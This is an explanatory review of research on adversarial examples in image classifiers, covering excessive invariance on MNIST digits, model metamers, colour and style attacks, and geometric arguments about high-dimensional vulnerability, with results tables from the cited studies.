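The pictures made by running the network backwards could differ from the originals by any amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that without a limit on the size of the change, an attack can be trivial, because the attacker can use an ordinary picture of another class that the classifier already misclassifies. They therefore looked for excessive invariance within the limits that researchers use to measure robustness.

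For a picture x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : x + Δ shows another class }.

If a network is robust only up to a budget below ε*(x), larger changes that leave the object alone may still change the label it gives. A network robust up to a budget above ε*(x) must give the old label to some pictures that now show something else. No budget avoids both errors, because some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moved the picture a Euclidean distance of 19, but random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

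A measure of distance that matched human judgement would solve the problem, but they prove that finding one is as hard as recognition itself. With such a measure, every picture would be closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, so a program could label a new picture by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

In MNIST, a simple example, each picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values between 0 (blank) and 1 (ink), most of them close to one end or the other. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that begins by rounding every value to 0 or 1. This makes it very robust, because most changes smaller than 0.5 disappear in the rounding. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.4 and starts with the digit 1, drawn as an upright stroke with a value of 1. The attacker fades the stroke to 0.6 and adds a slanting arm and a crossbar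 with a value of 0.4. A person sees a slightly uneven grey 4, but the classifier rounds 0.6 up to 1 and 0.4 down to 0, which exactly restores the original picture of the digit 1.

An attacker can also change a few pixels by a large amount. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 of its pixels change. The lower halves of the two digits are similar, so the main difference is whether the short stroke in the upper half is on the right or the left.

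### People and robust networks disagree about digits

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to make such pictures. For each of 100 test digits, it searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the original to look more like that digit while staying within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

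When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. When the limit was 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%. When the program could change a small number of pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55%.

The next table covers only the pictures that people had relabelled and gives the share for which each network also chose the new label. Binary-ABS is a defence that had kept 60% accuracy under conventional attacks with a budget of 0.4.

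| Change to the digit | Undefended network | Adversarially trained at 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| All pixels, up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every row. The exact percentages are uncertain because the last two rows use only a few dozen pictures, but the same pattern appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing budgets. The larger the budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the new label. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these pictures than the undefended one.

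One of the networks tested came with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on test digits were correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but its answers matched only 63% of the time with those of people who saw the altered digits. On the digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer will not change, and many of these digits had been altered enough that the right answer was different.

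Such a network can still do well on ordinary digits because MNIST contains few ambiguous ones, and because some features predict the class in this dataset without defining it. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even under changes of up to 0.4. Most researchers have worried about features that are useful but not robust, whereas this feature is too robust because it can stay the same while an 8 turns into something else.

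These budgets are far larger than those for photographs. A change of 0.4 is 102 of 255 brightness steps, whereas the common limit on ImageNet is 4. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks resisted changes that large. They cite evidence that similar problems begin at smaller budgets in other pictures. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and 25/255 can reliably mislead people about the small photographs in CIFAR-10. A change of 4/255 will rarely turn a photograph of a clearly visible object into a photograph of something else, so the conflict should matter little for today's ImageNet defences, though it would matter more if they could resist changes several times larger.

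In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a network to avoid both errors. They trained it on ordinary attacks and 500 digits whose class had been altered, using labels from ten people.

| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD, budget 0.3 | Digits redrawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
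| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, plus redrawn digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The combined training lowered resistance to PGD by about ten points and raised accuracy on redrawn digits by 13 points. Each of the last two columns comes from only 100 pictures, so the size of this trade-off is approximate. The labels mattered a great deal. When Rauter and colleagues instead further trained an ordinary network on altered digits labeled by the attack program, its accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%. The researchers needed people to label the digits because a program cannot reliably tell when a 3 has become a 5.

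### Pictures that only the network recognises

The digit experiments tested whether networks respond to changes that people notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started instead with pictures that a network treated as the same, then asked people what each one showed.

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather and colleagues made the equivalent for networks, called model metamers. They recorded a network's internal values at a chosen stage for a natural photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same values. Each stage in these networks depends only on the one before, so a match at one stage carries through to the final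 answer.

People sorted the metamers into 16 classes. Metamers made from early network stages looked much like the original photographs. People's accuracy fell with each later stage and was close to chance by the last ones, although the networks recognised the metamers as easily as the photographs. This happened in all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

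Feather and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted to discourage reliance on texture. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks, which suggests that reliance on texture is not the cause of the difficulty. A training method can therefore raise shape bias without giving a network human-like invariances.

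Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But even the best late-stage metamers were much less recognisable than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised one network's metamers far more often than the other's. The network with the more recognisable metamers used filters that remove fine detail before each reduction in resolution, while the other had a front end modelled on primary visual cortex.

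Most of these metamers look like noise, so they have no correct label for the network to miss. They show that a network can ignore almost everything people need to recognise an object, but not how often this leads to mistakes on real photographs.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise, which suggests that each network has invariances of its own. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by making metamers that matched several networks at once. Other networks could recognise late-stage metamers made from groups of convolutional networks, but not those made from single networks. Groups of vision transformers did not show the same improvement. Because the study used networks instead of people as judges, its results are better evidence of what networks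 share than of what people see.

### Attacks that leave the outline alone

If people name objects mainly by shape, an attacker can change colour as much as they like without misleading anyone. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, based an attack on this idea. They described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (strength of colour) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). The attack shifts the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts and leaves the value alone:

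H* = (H + δ_H) mod 1, S* = S + δ_S (kept between 0 and 1), V* = V.

The attacker doesn't need gradients. A program tries random color shifts, starting with small changes in saturation, and stops when the classifier makes a mistake or after 1,000 attempts. The resulting pictures might show a purple frog or a green horse.

| Network, tested on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary pictures | After the colour attack |
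|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained with random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Adversarial training gave almost no protection, because changing the hue alters pixel values by far more than the training covers. Training on colour-shifted images helped much more, but Hosseini and Poovendran warn that a network trained this way has probably not learned anything general about objects and may fail when an attacker changes something other than colour.

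The results also show that a deliberate attack fools VGG16 far more often than an unfamiliar image does. The first random hue shift fooled it on a little over 14% of pictures, while an attacker who could choose among up to 1,000 shifts fooled it on nearly all of them.

A designer could stop this attack completely by giving the classifier only the value channel, which the attack never alters. But pure red and pure green have the same value, so a classifier made invariant to hue in this way could miss the outline of a red apple among green leaves, which is obvious in colour.

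Style is another property that an attacker can change. A feature-space attack presented at the 2021 AAAI conference uses one network to turn a picture into feature maps and another to turn the maps back into a picture. Before the maps are turned back, the attacker adjusts the mean and spread of each one, the same two quantities that Mummadi and colleagues had randomised during training. This changes the picture's style while mostly preserving its layout. The researchers found that defences against small pixel changes offered little protection against this attack. A network trained to cope with random styles may still fail on the worst style an attacker can find.

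Burgert and colleagues found that more recent networks cope well with pictures turned grey. *ColorBench* (2025) sets vision-language models a harder test, shifting the hue of a whole picture or one segment by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and checking whether their answers stay the same. Because these shifts are fixed in advance, they do not measure resistance to an attacker who searches for the most damaging colour.

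Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, ran three colour attacks and three attacks based on image generators against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The six attacks together succeeded 6,924 times, in about 39% of all attempts. A network that resists small pixel changes on ImageNet can therefore still be fooled by larger, more meaningful changes, though less often than the CIFAR-10 results might suggest.

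The 346 people in that study rated whether each picture looked modified, and none of the six attacks produced pictures that passed as unmodified. This matters if someone is checking the pictures, but it doesn't mean that people misidentified what they showed, because a person can see that a lizard's colour is wrong and still call it a lizard.

### Geometry and the number of pixels

Some researchers argue that some vulnerability is unavoidable whatever features a classifier uses, because images have so many pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued this using an artificial task in which a classifier must tell apart points on two concentric spheres. They proved that if the classifier misclassifies even a small fixed share of one sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

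The reason is that high-dimensional spheres have nearly all their surface close to any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1, a point's height above the equator varies with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Suppose a classifier is wrong only inside a cap around the north pole that covers 0.1% of the surface. The cap begins about 3.1 standard deviations above the equator, so a typical point is roughly 3.1/√d away from it. In 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a standard ImageNet picture, that is

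3.1 / √150,528 ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1% of the radius. On an ordinary three-dimensional globe, a cap of the same relative size would be about 86 degrees from the equator. A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors furthest from everything else, so errors scattered over the sphere would be closer still.

Shafahi and colleagues (2018) extended this reasoning to other spaces, including pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. Since the argument doesn't depend on which features a classifier uses, it would apply equally to one that used outlines or parts.

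But it assumes that pictures are spread widely through the space of possible pixel values. Photographs are not, since almost every random choice of pixel values looks like static. If the pictures in each class occupy a small enough region, the bound no longer implies that errors are close. Nakkiran's black and white images are an extreme example, because a suitable classifier can withstand large changes to them however many pixels they have. Doubling a photograph's width and height quadruples the number of pixels but adds nothing to the scene, so pictures can be much less varied than their pixel count suggests.

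Nobody knows precisely how photographs are distributed, so we cannot tell from the theory whether a classifier could resist all changes of 4/255. The theory also applies only to classifiers that make some errors. On the two spheres, a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre makes no errors and can withstand any change smaller than half the gap between the spheres.

Features matter even in this artificial task. Jacobsen and colleagues examined a classifier that measures distance from the centre but ignores 10 of 500 coordinates. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier is almost perfect on randomly chosen points. On the inner sphere, the ten ignored coordinates typically have a combined length of about 0.14. An attacker who increases this to about 0.84 moves the point to the outer sphere, since

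√(0.99² + 0.84²) ≈ 1.3,

but the classifier still gives the old answer. The attacker can also start on the outer sphere and shift length from the other coordinates into the ignored ones until the classifier wrongly answers "inner". The same blind spot thus produces excessive invariance in one case and excessive sensitivity in the other, and using all 500 coordinates would remove both.

### Choosing what a classifier should ignore

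Before building an invariance into a classifier, a designer has to know whether the label ever depends on what the classifier will ignore. Colour rarely matters for recognising a bicycle, but it shows whether a traffic light means stop or whether a tomato is ripe. Similarly, a classifier that relies on shape alone cannot distinguish two classes that share an outline.

The designer also needs to know how far the property can change before the object becomes something else, and who will choose the change. A camera maker may only need a classifier that copes with common shifts in lighting, while someone trying to get past a content filter may try a thousand colours.

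Testing only for stability can miss the harm an invariance does. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026), a study outside vision, trained networks that solve problems on graphs (sets of points joined by lines) to keep their answers when an irrelevant piece was attached. The training worked, but the networks also became less responsive to attached pieces that did change the correct answer. They responded to 97.6% of these before training and to between 66.0% and 79.0% afterwards. Testing only edits to the original graph would have missed this loss, because the response to those edits stayed above 99%. For an image classifier trained to ignore colour, the equivalent test would include pairs of objects that differ only in colour and have different names.
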